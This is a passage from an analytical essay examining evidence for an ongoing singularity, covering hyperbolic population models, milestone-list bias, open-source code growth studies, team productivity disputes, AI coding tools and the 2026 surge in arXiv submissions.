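Once population has caught up with technology, it stays at a fixed fraction of what technology can support, so the two grow at the same percentage rate. In the second equation, technology's rate is cN, so population also grows at cN. This gives dN/dt = cN², which produces a hyperbola and has the same form as the example that became infinite in year 25. With c taken from von Foerster's figures, a population of 3 billion grows at about 1.7 per cent a year and one of 6 billion at about 3.4 per cent.

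Heylighen reports that the model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. This fit is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Modis warns that two series can be perfectly correlated while one rises steeply and the other hardly at all, and that a close fit does not rule out other curves. He fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century population and found the agreement "astonishing".

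The model broke down after 1962. Its first equation assumes that population grows to the limit that technology allows, which stopped being true as families became richer and safer. Heylighen thinks the feedback may have continued in another form, with growth in numbers giving way to growth in health, education and wealth, which also make people more inventive. If so, technology could still be on a hyperbolic path, and he puts the singularity around 2040. But he admits that this "human potential" is hard to quantify. Until someone measures it, it cannot replace the evidence that population data once provided, though Heylighen suggests that productivity indices might supply some.

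### Milestones that crowd towards the present

The straight line in Kurzweil's plot of major events means that the time from each event to the next is a roughly constant fraction of the time from that event to the present. If one milestone came 1,000 years ago, the next might have come 500 years ago and the one after that 250 years ago.

Such a series always bunches up at the present day, whenever that is. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated their date from the data, whereas a plot that measures time backwards from now fixes the date in advance. Kurzweil's line stopped some decades short of the present. Kelly writes that when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, it seemed to place the singularity at that moment. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening in his own time.

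Modis collected lists of turning points from various sources and merged 302 entries into 28 clusters, or milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He had no direct measurement of how much each milestone changed the world, so he assumed that all were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next. The calculated change is therefore inversely proportional to the gap between milestones, and it grows by definition if the gaps shrink.

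Modis's last five clusters are the Renaissance (539 years before 2000), the Industrial Revolution (223), modern physics (100), the transistor and nuclear energy (50), and the internet (5). The gaps between them are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. The final gap is barely shorter than the one before it, which is one reason Modis slightly preferred an S-shaped pattern.

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve. On the exponential curve, change roughly doubles with each milestone, so each gap between milestones is about half the last. Change therefore grows exponentially with the number of milestones but hyperbolically in calendar time, and it becomes infinite at a finite date because the gaps add up to a finite length of time. The exponential fit put new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The S-shaped fit put the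 next milestone in 2033. Twenty years after his first forecasts, Modis found in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential fit's three dated milestones had appeared, and suggested that the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in artificial intelligence and related fields.

This test is partly subjective because Modis also judges what counts as a milestone, and someone else might well include the AI systems of the early 2020s. But no plausible list has a milestone every six days in 2022, so the exponential version fails even on a generous count.

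The more basic complaint is that the choice of events creates the curve. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends amount to connecting arbitrarily chosen dots. Modis, playing devil's advocate against his own data, suggests that memory might explain the pattern by itself, because people know more about recent events and rate them more highly, but remember only the largest events of the distant past. An acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years.

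Kurzweil's defence was that the pattern appears in fifteen independent lists, so he could not have picked the events to suit his argument. Modis, who supplied the lists, replies that they were not all independent. One consisted of his own guesses, he had added the dates to another, and the fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Even fifteen independent lists would show only that one man's taste did not produce the curve. The compilers were all modern people looking back from about the same date, so they would share any bias towards the recent past.

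Modis also objects that natural growth always eventually becomes an S-curve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil accepts this. According to Modis, Kurzweil thinks that the overall limit lies too far beyond the singularity to matter, and that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve.

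He may be right, but no one can tell from the early part of an S-curve how high it will go. From twentieth-century data, Modis forecast that world population would level off at about 9 billion. When he used data going back to the time of Christ, he got 1.75 trillion, give or take 75 per cent. A forecaster who can be out by a factor of nearly 200 on a well-documented quantity cannot reliably say when technology must slow down.

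### What a series would have to show

Evidence for a finite-time singularity has to show the percentage growth rate rising with the level through several doublings, because the three kinds of growth look alike over a short period. One simple check is to plot 1 divided by the quantity against time. The hyperbola in the first example gives a straight line that reaches zero in year 25, while exponential growth gives a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. The line is straight only if the percentage growth rate is proportional to the level, so weaker feedback needs a more careful fit.

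The hyperbola must also fit better than the alternatives, including an S-curve and a single step up to a higher constant rate. The date at which it becomes infinite should stay roughly the same as new data arrive. The series should be a count or measurement made by rules fixed in advance, which excludes lists of great events compiled afterwards. These conditions apply equally to the growth of code, scientific papers and population.

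World population came close to meeting all of these conditions for most of two thousand years, but the forecast still failed. Passing the tests therefore shows only that growth has been hyperbolic so far. Whether it stays hyperbolic depends on what drives it, and population growth was driven by people turning extra resources into extra children.

No real population, stock of code or body of knowledge can be infinite, so a formula that gives infinity must leave out something that changes the growth before then. The formula has to stop working by the date at which it gives infinity, and it may stop much sooner. Population growth stopped following the curve about sixty years before that date, when there were fewer than 4 billion people and they had not run out of room. The formula also doesn't indicate what will happen afterward, which could be a slowdown, a collapse or some new kind of growth.

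## Whether open-source software grows ever faster

Premise 4 is easier to test on code than on population, because version control systems record each set of edits, called a commit, with its author, date and a short description. Researchers can count commits, files or lines of code going back decades, using rules fixed in advance.

### Growth since the 1990s

Deshpande and Riehle (2008), in *The Total Growth of Open Source*, used data from Ohloh, a company that indexed open-source repositories. They added up the code in the 5,122 projects whose websites had the most incoming links, month by month from January 1995 to December 2006, leaving out blank lines and comments. An exponential curve fitted best. The total number of lines doubled every 12.5 months and the number of projects every 13.9 months.

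Programmers often paste in code that already exists, which inflates the total. Deshpande and Riehle therefore repeated the calculation without commits of more than 3,060 lines, and the doubling time rose to 14.9 months. The choice of projects is harder to correct for. All 5,122 were popular at the time of sampling, and many packages that people used in 1998 had since become too obscure to qualify. The early totals are probably too low as a result, which makes growth look faster than it was.

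Even in this sample, the percentage growth rate does not seem to have risen. With pasted code included, the fitted curve for monthly additions doubles every 14.9 months and the curve for the total every 12.5 months, so additions were shrinking as a share of the total. This is weak evidence, since Deshpande and Riehle fitted the two curves separately. Earlier researchers had mostly found that single projects grow linearly or quadratically, which means their percentage growth rate falls over time. The total could still grow exponentially because people kept starting new projects.

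*Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) uses a far larger collection, the February 2018 copy of Software Heritage, an archive that tries to preserve all public source code. The copy held almost 4 billion distinct files and 943 million commits. The paper counts each file and commit only the first time it appeared anywhere. The numbers are small and irregular before 1999, when SourceForge, the first popular site for hosting projects, opened. Growth since then has been steadily exponential. Original commits doubled about every 30 months and original files about every 22 months, or growth of 31 and 45 per cent a year.

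Commits doubled seven or eight times over that period, enough to rule out strong hyperbolic growth. If the doubling time had started at 30 months and halved each time, the eighth doubling would have taken about a week, and all eight would have fitted into five years. Weaker feedback would be harder to detect, though if absolute growth had been proportional to the number of commits raised to the power 1.1, the percentage growth rate would still have risen by about three quarters over eight doublings.

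*The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) repeats the two doubling times from this analysis, so it is not a second measurement.

Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, went back to the Ohloh database, by then called Open Hub, to see whether exponential growth had lasted. Across 172,833 projects from 1991 to 2020, monthly commits, contributors and lines of code added all grew exponentially until about 2009, peaked in the spring of 2013 and then declined. In the peak month, programmers added 184 million lines. By the end of 2020, monthly additions of code and commits were back to about their 2005 level.

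In 2020 programmers were adding about as much code per month as in 2005. Because the total had grown for another fifteen years, its percentage growth rate must have fallen a long way.

| Study | Sample | What was counted | Doubling time | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and Riehle | 5,122 popular projects, 1995–2006 | Total lines of code | 12.5 or 14.9 months | Held, or fell slightly |
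| Rousseau and colleagues | Software Heritage archive, mainly 1999–2018 | Original commits | 30 months | Held |
| Rousseau and colleagues | The same | Original files | 22 months | Held |
| Dorner and colleagues | 172,833 projects, 1991–2020 | Lines, commits and contributors per month | None after about 2009 | Held at first, then fell |

### Why the archives disagree

Software Heritage shows steady growth in years when Open Hub shows a decline. Dorner and colleagues think the two collections hold different things. Open Hub lists projects with an open-source licence, while Software Heritage keeps all public code, including personal websites and teaching examples. They also point to duplicated code in Software Heritage. Exact copies cannot explain the doubling times, because Rousseau and colleagues counted identical copies only once, but a copied file with a single altered character would still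 count as new.

The decline in Open Hub may be partly an artefact. About half of its 355,111 listed projects had no activity data, and Dorner and colleagues suspect that Open Hub had become worse at detecting new projects. They also excluded extreme monthly values, such as any month in which a project had more than 26 contributors. This filter removed data from the largest projects, including Linux, and 38 per cent of all lines of code. If work was moving from small projects to large ones, the filter would exaggerate a decline or create one.

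Software Heritage has the opposite weakness, since it includes a lot that nobody else will ever build on. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, started with more than 125 million repositories on GitHub, the most popular hosting site, and looked for software that people had developed together. They dropped repositories with only one developer, fewer than 50 commits or less than 100 days between the first commit and the last. Then they dropped forks and repositories used for other purposes, such as storing files. About 1.8 million repositories, or 1.4 per cent, were left. The total number of repositories is therefore a very poor measure of collaboration.

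Techdirt's *Academic Study Says Open Source Has Peaked*, reporting on the early version of the Open Hub study, noted that most open-source projects are inactive and that most of those never receive another contribution.

Neither archive isolates the code that other people use to make more code, which matters most to the claim that the singularity is already here. Still, no series up to 2020 shows a rising percentage growth rate. Premise 4 holds for those years only in the sense that yearly additions grew, and if the Open Hub data are right, they stopped growing after 2013.

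### Brooks's law and its challengers

Growth could still become hyperbolic if contributors made one another more productive. Suppose the number of contributors rises in proportion to the stock of code, x, and their combined output rises as the 4/3 power of their number. Then dx/dt is proportional to x^(4/3), and x becomes infinite at a finite date. If the power is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

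Most software engineers would expect a power below 1. Frederick Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need teaching, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Five people form 10 pairs, while 50 form 1,225, so if every pair has to coordinate, the work of coordinating grows much faster than the team. Psychologists call a similar pattern the Ringelmann effect, after a French agricultural engineer who reported in 1913 that each person produces less as their group gets larger.

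Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found the reverse in open source in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* They studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into 250-day periods and each period into five-day windows, then compared the number of people who committed something in each window with the amount they committed. On average, output rose as the 4/3 power of the number of active contributors, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the power was 1.5, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.8.

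The three propose two explanations. One is that contributions trigger further contributions. Somebody adds a feature, and somebody else fixes a bug in it or uses it to build another feature. In their model, successful projects run close to a critical point at which each commit triggers one more on average. Below that point, activity dies away unless people keep making unprompted commits, and above it, activity can explode. The chain reaction in Yudkowsky's account of an intelligence explosion would have to be above the critical point.

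The other explanation is that a few programmers make far more commits than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If contributions are unequal enough, total output rises faster than the size of the group even when everybody works alone. Both explanations are consistent with the exponent, but only the first would support the claim that a singularity is already here.

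Deadlines could also produce a superlinear pattern across five-day windows. Before a deadline, more people than usual may commit something, and each may commit more than usual, even if nobody makes anyone else more productive.

A second group, led by Ingo Scholtes and also at ETH Zurich, got the opposite result from 58 popular GitHub projects, each with more than 50 contributors. They measured output by the number of characters changed in a week and defined the team as everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) gives the exponents. Output per team member fell as the 0.86 power of team size, so doubling a team cut output per member by about 45 per cent and raised total output by only 10 per cent. When Scholtes's group counted commits instead of characters, the power was 0.75, and doubling the team raised total output by 19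 per cent.

Output per person *active that week* fell much less, by about 22 per cent for each doubling of the team when measured in characters. The results were also widely scattered, with team size accounting for 8 to 44 per cent of the variation, depending on the measure.

### Why the method matters

Maillart and Sornette replied that their critics had looked only at large projects, while 134 of their own 164 had fewer than 50 developers. They found superlinear production mainly where no more than 30 to 50 people were active at once. Output per person was roughly constant above that size. They also objected to using averages, which can mislead when a few people do most of the work. In their view, both groups could be right about projects of different sizes.

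They disagreed about commits too. Scholtes's group had argued that every active member has, by definition, made at least one commit, so the number of commits must rise at least as fast as the number of people. Maillart and Sornette answered with an invented team in which the busiest member makes 10 commits and the others make progressively fewer. Five people make 32 commits in all, and 25 people make 86, far fewer than five times as many. The example refutes the argument for teams of that size. But their formula cannot hold for teams of more than 100, because the hundredth member makes just one commit and an active member cannot make fewer.

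Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, ran each group's method on both sets of projects to test whether the choice of projects explained the dispute. The choice of method clearly mattered more. With Sornette's method, they found superlinear production in 55 of Scholtes's 58 large projects. With Scholtes's method, they found sublinear production in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set, which consisted mostly of small projects.

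Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to two details. To reproduce Sornette's results, they had to exclude periods without a highly significant relationship between team size and output, which left out the flattest slopes. Scholtes's group had included the first days of each project on GitHub, when a few people may upload a lot of older code and so appear extremely productive. Gut and Goldman removed the significance filter from Sornette's method and the first 330 days from Scholtes's. About 85 per cent of all the projects were then superlinear by Sornette's method, and about 37 per cent by Scholtes's.

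How a team is defined may explain much of the remaining gap, though Gut and Goldman left the effect of these time windows for later work. A five-day window leaves out anyone who was idle that week, while a 295-day window includes people who corrected one spelling mistake and never contributed again.

Gote and colleagues, who include all three members of Scholtes's original group, later tried to avoid the problem of project size by sampling 201 projects across ten size ranges, from two developers to more than 1,700. They again found that output per person fell strongly as teams grew. But according to Gut and Goldman, teams of fewer than 20 in that study showed slight economies of scale. Both sides have therefore found a gain in small groups, while the effect in large projects still depends on how researchers measure it. Premise 3 is about contributors everywhere joining one loop, so a gain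 among 20 or 30 people gives it little support.

Brooks's law does not limit open source as a whole, because people who would get in each other's way can start separate projects. The total that Deshpande and Riehle measured grew exponentially in this way, while typical projects did not. But if growth comes from more people and more projects, each about as productive as before, there is no reason to expect the percentage growth rate to rise.

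### Code written and software used

Since 2022, AI tools have given programmers another way to produce more code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's internal records and public traces on GitHub to determine when each started using AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because a developer in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

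The first tools, which suggested code as the programmer typed, raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that carry out whole tasks alone brought it to 180 per cent. The gains were much smaller closer to the finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits, and 2.5 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody else reviews before they enter the main version. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

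Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new applications had increased since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, more mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months, which they measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new applications found almost no users. These applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

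The developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they were starting a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They also cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, though newer agents may do better. But a release may now contain more than it used to, so a 30 per cent rise in releases could understate the gain.

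Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review the code and prepare the releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for missing review. Suppose, for simplicity, that code and review have equal weight in a single stage of production. With C for the amount of code and R for the amount of review, both starting at 1, the stage's output under their kind of formula is

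[(C^−3 + R^−3) / 2]^(−1/3)

If C rises to 2.8 while R stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. If C becomes infinite, output rises only to 1.26, so with these numbers a literal singularity in the quantity of code would increase finished software by about a quarter. The limit would rise if AI also took over the reviewing or wrote code that needed less of it. Demirer and colleagues regard both as open possibilities.

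New repositories and pull requests across GitHub have reportedly risen substantially since early 2025. This may be the first sign since open source's early years that its percentage growth rate is rising. However, the increase is too recent to show whether the rate will keep rising or has stepped up once, as the world's economic growth rate did in the Industrial Revolution.

### What compounds and what holds it back

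*The Open Source Singularity* advises readers to write open-source software that makes it easier to write open-source software or, better still, software that makes it easier to write those tools. The essay gives no data, but the mechanism is real, because improving a shared code library helps every program that adopts the new version.

People reuse code on a large scale. Rousseau and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 4 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, in which almost 70 per cent of the code consisted of exact copies of other files. They also found that the average number of original files in a commit doubled about every seven years. Better tools for handling large changes might explain this, but the researchers leave the question open.

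AI coding tools are a striking case of the same loop. Demirer and colleagues attribute the early use of language models in programming partly to the large supply of code to train them on. Programmers who published their work for other reasons thus helped to make tools that now write more code. (Whether AI systems also improve AI itself is a separate question.)

Reusing code does not by itself make growth accelerate. If a new library saves every programmer a tenth of their working time, they can write about 11 per cent more code from then on, but this gain happens only once. For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, later tools would have to arrive sooner or save more time, and someone would have to use the saved time to build them.

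Building on other people's work also has drawbacks. Gut and Goldman report a finding by Gote and colleagues that productivity is lower where developers make more of their edits to code somebody else wrote. This is a problem for the claim that the singularity is already here, because that claim relies on such edits. Copying a file avoids this loss of productivity at first, but if the original contains a security flaw, so does every copy, and somebody has to find and repair each one.

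A few people do much of this work. Maillart and Sornette cite research in which a project's core team writes up to 90 per cent of its code. Dorner and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline in Open Hub, including overloaded reviewers, volunteers who contribute only occasionally, and code so complex that it puts newcomers off, but they did not test any of them. AI tools make overloaded reviewers more likely, since maintainers have to check the extra pull requests when a developer sends 2.5 times as many.

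## Whether scientific publication and discovery grow ever faster

Scientific papers allow a longer test of premise 4 than software does, because scientists have published journals since 1665. But papers are harder to interpret than commits, because a commit changes the code while a paper only reports a finding, which other scientists may judge wrong, trivial or already familiar. The number of papers could therefore grow ever faster while knowledge grew at a steady or slowing rate.

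### Three and a half centuries of papers

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that science follows a law of exponential growth: "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". This is growth at a constant percentage rate. In *Little Science, Big Science*, his lectures of 1963, Price pointed out that if the number of scientists grew another hundredfold, there would be two of them for every man, woman, child and dog. He called this "scientific doomsday" and put it less than a century away, but he expected shortages of people and money to slow growth into an S-curve before then.

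Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested the law on four databases of publications, the longest starting in 1670 and all ending in 2018. Their figures are cumulative, counting every publication up to each year. A single exponential curve fitted to the whole period grows at 4.10 per cent a year and doubles every 17.3 years. Splitting the period into phases gave a much better fit.

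| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87 per cent | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62 per cent | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78 per cent | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08 per cent | 14.0 years |

The growth rate of scientific publications rose with industrialization, fell during decades of depression and world war, and then recovered. At these rates, the stock of publications in 2018 was about 370 times the stock in 1881, yet it was growing slightly more slowly than before 1881. Even weak feedback should have noticeably raised the growth rate over so large an increase. If absolute growth had been proportional to the stock raised to the power 1.1, the percentage growth rate would have risen from 5.6 to roughly 10 per cent.

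Price's S-curve has not clearly appeared either. For all publications together, a single exponential fitted better than a single S-curve. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the S-curve fitted slightly better, but curves with several phases fitted better than both.

The early figures are uncertain because Bornmann and colleagues had to estimate many values from before 1900. They also found growth of almost 23 per cent a year in the physical and technical sciences between 1793 and 1810, which they could not explain.

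An earlier study gives more support to the claim that the singularity is already here. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) found three phases, with the growth rate roughly tripling from each phase to the next, from under 1 per cent a year before the middle of the eighteenth century to 8 or 9 per cent by 2012. But Bornmann and Mutz estimated these rates by counting the works that recent papers cite, by year of publication. Scientists seldom cite very old papers, so this method misses a larger share of them the further back it goes and overstates growth. Lists of historical milestones have the same bias towards the recent past.

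The number of scientific papers can grow without individual scientists becoming more productive. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Later researchers put their names to more papers than their predecessors had, but also had more co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly declined. As with open source, total output grew mainly because more people contributed.

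### The surge of 2026

The databases stop in 2018, but preprints give a more current picture. The largest preprint server is arXiv, which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have used since 1991. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The doubling time fell from eight years to two, as it would under hyperbolic growth.

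Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used the monthly record of submissions to find when growth had changed and in which fields. Submissions had grown by about 9 per cent a year for three decades, but he found that the growth rate changed twice after the pandemic. It first rose in mid-2022, because computer scientists were writing many more papers about AI. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing at about 8 per cent a year until November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT.

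The second break came between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after AI companies released models that could work through long tasks on their own. This time growth sped up mostly outside computer science. Mathematics submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Theoretical particle physicists posted 22 per cent more papers in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, after a rise of 4 per cent the year before. Growth slowed from 14 to 11 per cent among experimental particle physicists, who need accelerators and large teams.

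Contaldi attributes about two thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors, and the rest to more papers per author and smaller teams. The number of single-author papers rose by about 70 per cent in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. He thinks this pattern is what one would expect if AI tools had become able to complete a piece of desk research. For his own paper, an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours. He estimates that this would otherwise have taken at least a working week. But his evidence that AI contributed to the growth is its timing and its pattern across fields, and he did not identify which papers people had written with AI.

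The server's managers responded in October by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

This is the best evidence so far that the percentage growth rate of scientific output is rising. But the surge is less than a year old and could be a one-time jump to a higher level of output. It has also barely affected the total stock of papers. If a stock has been growing by 9 per cent a year, and one year's additions exceed the previous year's by 30 per cent instead of the usual 9, the stock grows by 10.7 per cent that year. Submissions would have to keep accelerating for years before growth in the stock resembled a hyperbola.

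### How much language models add

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who started using language models to draft papers produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more of them, depending on their field and background. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) puts the average gains at 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences.

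These gains may be largely an artefact of how adoption was dated. Kusumegi and colleagues could not see who was using a language model, so they ran a detector over abstracts and dated each scientist's adoption to the first month in which it flagged one. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet object in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that someone who posts three papers in a month gives the detector three chances to flag something, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month, after a run of quieter ones. The critics repeated the analysis with papers flagged at random, with papers flagged for neutral keywords, and with data from before ChatGPT existed, and each time output appeared to rise after "adoption".

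Contaldi's totals support the critics for the years before 2026. If many physicists and mathematicians had each been writing a third more papers, submissions in their fields should have risen above trend, and they did not. But perhaps few people in those fields were using the tools.

Papers themselves also changed little in those years. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in length, structure and range of topics continued after 2022. Words such as "underscore" became more common, and "delve" rose and then fell. The data end just as the surge in submissions begins.

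### More manuscripts than readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That day's release was about a tenth as large as the number of papers mathematicians had posted on arXiv in all of September. A specialist who checked one manuscript a week would need about fourteen years to check them all.

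OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (金融界, 2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Mistakes spread quickly when papers build on each other this fast. One group of mathematicians objected that nobody in the profession had asked for the work, called the mass release a display of power, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI.

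About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a program can verify, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to write proofs in this form. Verification settles whether a proof is correct, but people still have to decide which results matter and learn them well enough to use them.

In most other fields no program can confirm a result, and the signs readers used to judge a paper's quality are becoming unreliable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to go with better papers, but among papers written with AI it now tends to go with worse ones. Reviewers are also turning to AI. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for a large machine learning conference in late 2025.

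A paper can contribute to the next one only after a person or machine has read and used it, so having many free papers is not enough to sustain the loop in premise 2.

### Donoho's reproducibility singularity

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, offers the strongest argument that some scientists already work inside a singularity. He thinks the ease with which researchers can rerun and improve each other's work matters far more than the number of papers. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that progress in certain fields has become dramatically faster since about 2013 because three practices matured together.

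Researchers share their data, share code that lets anyone re-run the whole analysis, and compete in public challenges. Each challenge sets a task, a common dataset and a numerical score, and ranks the entries on a leaderboard. Donoho uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for when anyone can access all three immediately with a single line of code. A researcher who hears of a new result can then start running the experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes.

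Donoho argues that progress is slower if shared data, shared code or a competitive challenge is missing. Entrants in the million-dollar Netflix prize for predicting film ratings had shared data and a leaderboard, but they did not have to share their code, so rivals could not build on it. Clinical researchers often publish their methods but must keep patient records private. Scientists who share data and code without a challenge have no agreed task on which to compete. Open-source software is therefore necessary but not sufficient in Donoho's scheme, which counts against the broader claim that open source is already a singularity.

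Donoho's main example is machine learning. Someone posts a better score, others download the code and adjust it, and one of them soon posts a better score still. Because checking a rival's result takes almost no effort, researchers trust results they would once have doubted, and many more of them can join in. Donoho also saw new methods spread like internet memes. When he was working with a computational biologist on gene activity in single cells, they were at first unsure they could trust a new program called Seurat. Within a few meetings, they had to use it if they wanted colleagues to take them seriously. Seurat was easier to install and apply to new data than competing programs.

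Donoho takes from Kurzweil's plot of historical milestones the criterion that a singularity arrives when the time between notable events falls to zero. He argues that the time needed to reproduce a computational result has dropped essentially to zero, and that the time a field needs to adopt a new method is therefore dropping essentially to zero too. On that basis he proposes that "we are at a singularity".

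Donoho keeps the acceleration in von Neumann's remark, but he finds "essential singularity" too dramatic and thinks it goes too far to say that human affairs could not continue. His calmer version is that technology seems to be approaching "a new era of unprecedented rapid change", though he admits that nobody would still be discussing the remark if von Neumann had put it that way. He adds that a mathematical singularity need not involve anything infinite. For example, a function that jumps from −1 to 1 has a singularity at the jump because it is discontinuous there.

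He rejected the idea of an AI singularity. He thought the public had mistaken a stream of advances from an open research community for a mysterious power inside a few companies. He also argued that making models bigger brings very poor returns. If a score rises by one point each time spending rises tenfold, three more points cost a thousand times as much, and he thought nobody could afford another such increase. He expected companies that kept their models and data secret to lose their lead to the open community. The 722 manuscripts are some evidence against this forecast. They came from a model that outsiders cannot run, so readers can check the proofs but cannot reproduce the process that found them.

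### A singularity or a change of pace

Donoho's criterion concerns the time between notable events, but most of his evidence concerns how long people take to reproduce a result or adopt a method. Those times can fall to almost nothing while notable events remain well apart. Suppose a team needs six months to reproduce a rival's result and another six to improve on it. If reproduction becomes instant, improvements arrive every six months instead of every twelve, but the interval then stops shrinking. For it to keep shrinking, people would also have to spend less and less time having ideas and running new experiments.

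In Donoho's vaccine example, virologists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and other laboratories had candidate vaccines very soon afterwards, but millions of people waited about a year for a dose. Donoho himself attributes the remaining delay to politics, regulation, manufacturing and public outreach, which a shared dataset can't speed up very much.

The causal claim is also uncertain. Machine learning researchers adopted all three practices in the same years that they gained far more computing power and billions of dollars of investment. Donoho believes the practices mattered most, and that another technique would have succeeded if deep learning had not. He may be right, since challenges produced steady gains in speech and face recognition in earlier decades with much less money. But he compares fields informally, and fields that suit challenges may have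 problems that are easier to score.

Donoho describes what is best called a change of pace in some fields. It is a singularity in his mathematical sense of a visible break, but so would be the Industrial Revolution. He drops von Neumann's idea that human affairs could not continue, which is what distinguished a singularity from rapid progress. Even if his whole argument is accepted, it gives no reason to expect runaway growth, though it does support the useful advice that scientists should share data and code and set up leaderboards.

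### When scientists lost contact

Better evidence that communication speeds up discovery comes from the First World War and its aftermath, when governments and scientists cut off communication between the two sides. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied this period in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). From 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its allies could hardly get each other's journals. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of international conferences and associations in a boycott that formally lasted until 1926.

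The three economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. A simple comparison of output before and after 1914 could not separate the effect of lost communication from the many other ways the war harmed science. When communication stopped, the first group's output fell more. They published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents.

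This strongly supports the idea behind premise 3, that researchers in different places make each other more productive. Productivity fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Access to a small number of excellent papers seems to have mattered far more than access to the literature in general.

The study shows what happens when scientists lose contact, but the gain from adding more contact may be much smaller. A physicist in 1920 who could not get a foreign journal might miss a major discovery for years. Physicists today can download nearly every new paper on the day it appears, so they lack the time to read papers rather than access to them.

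### Whether new papers change anything

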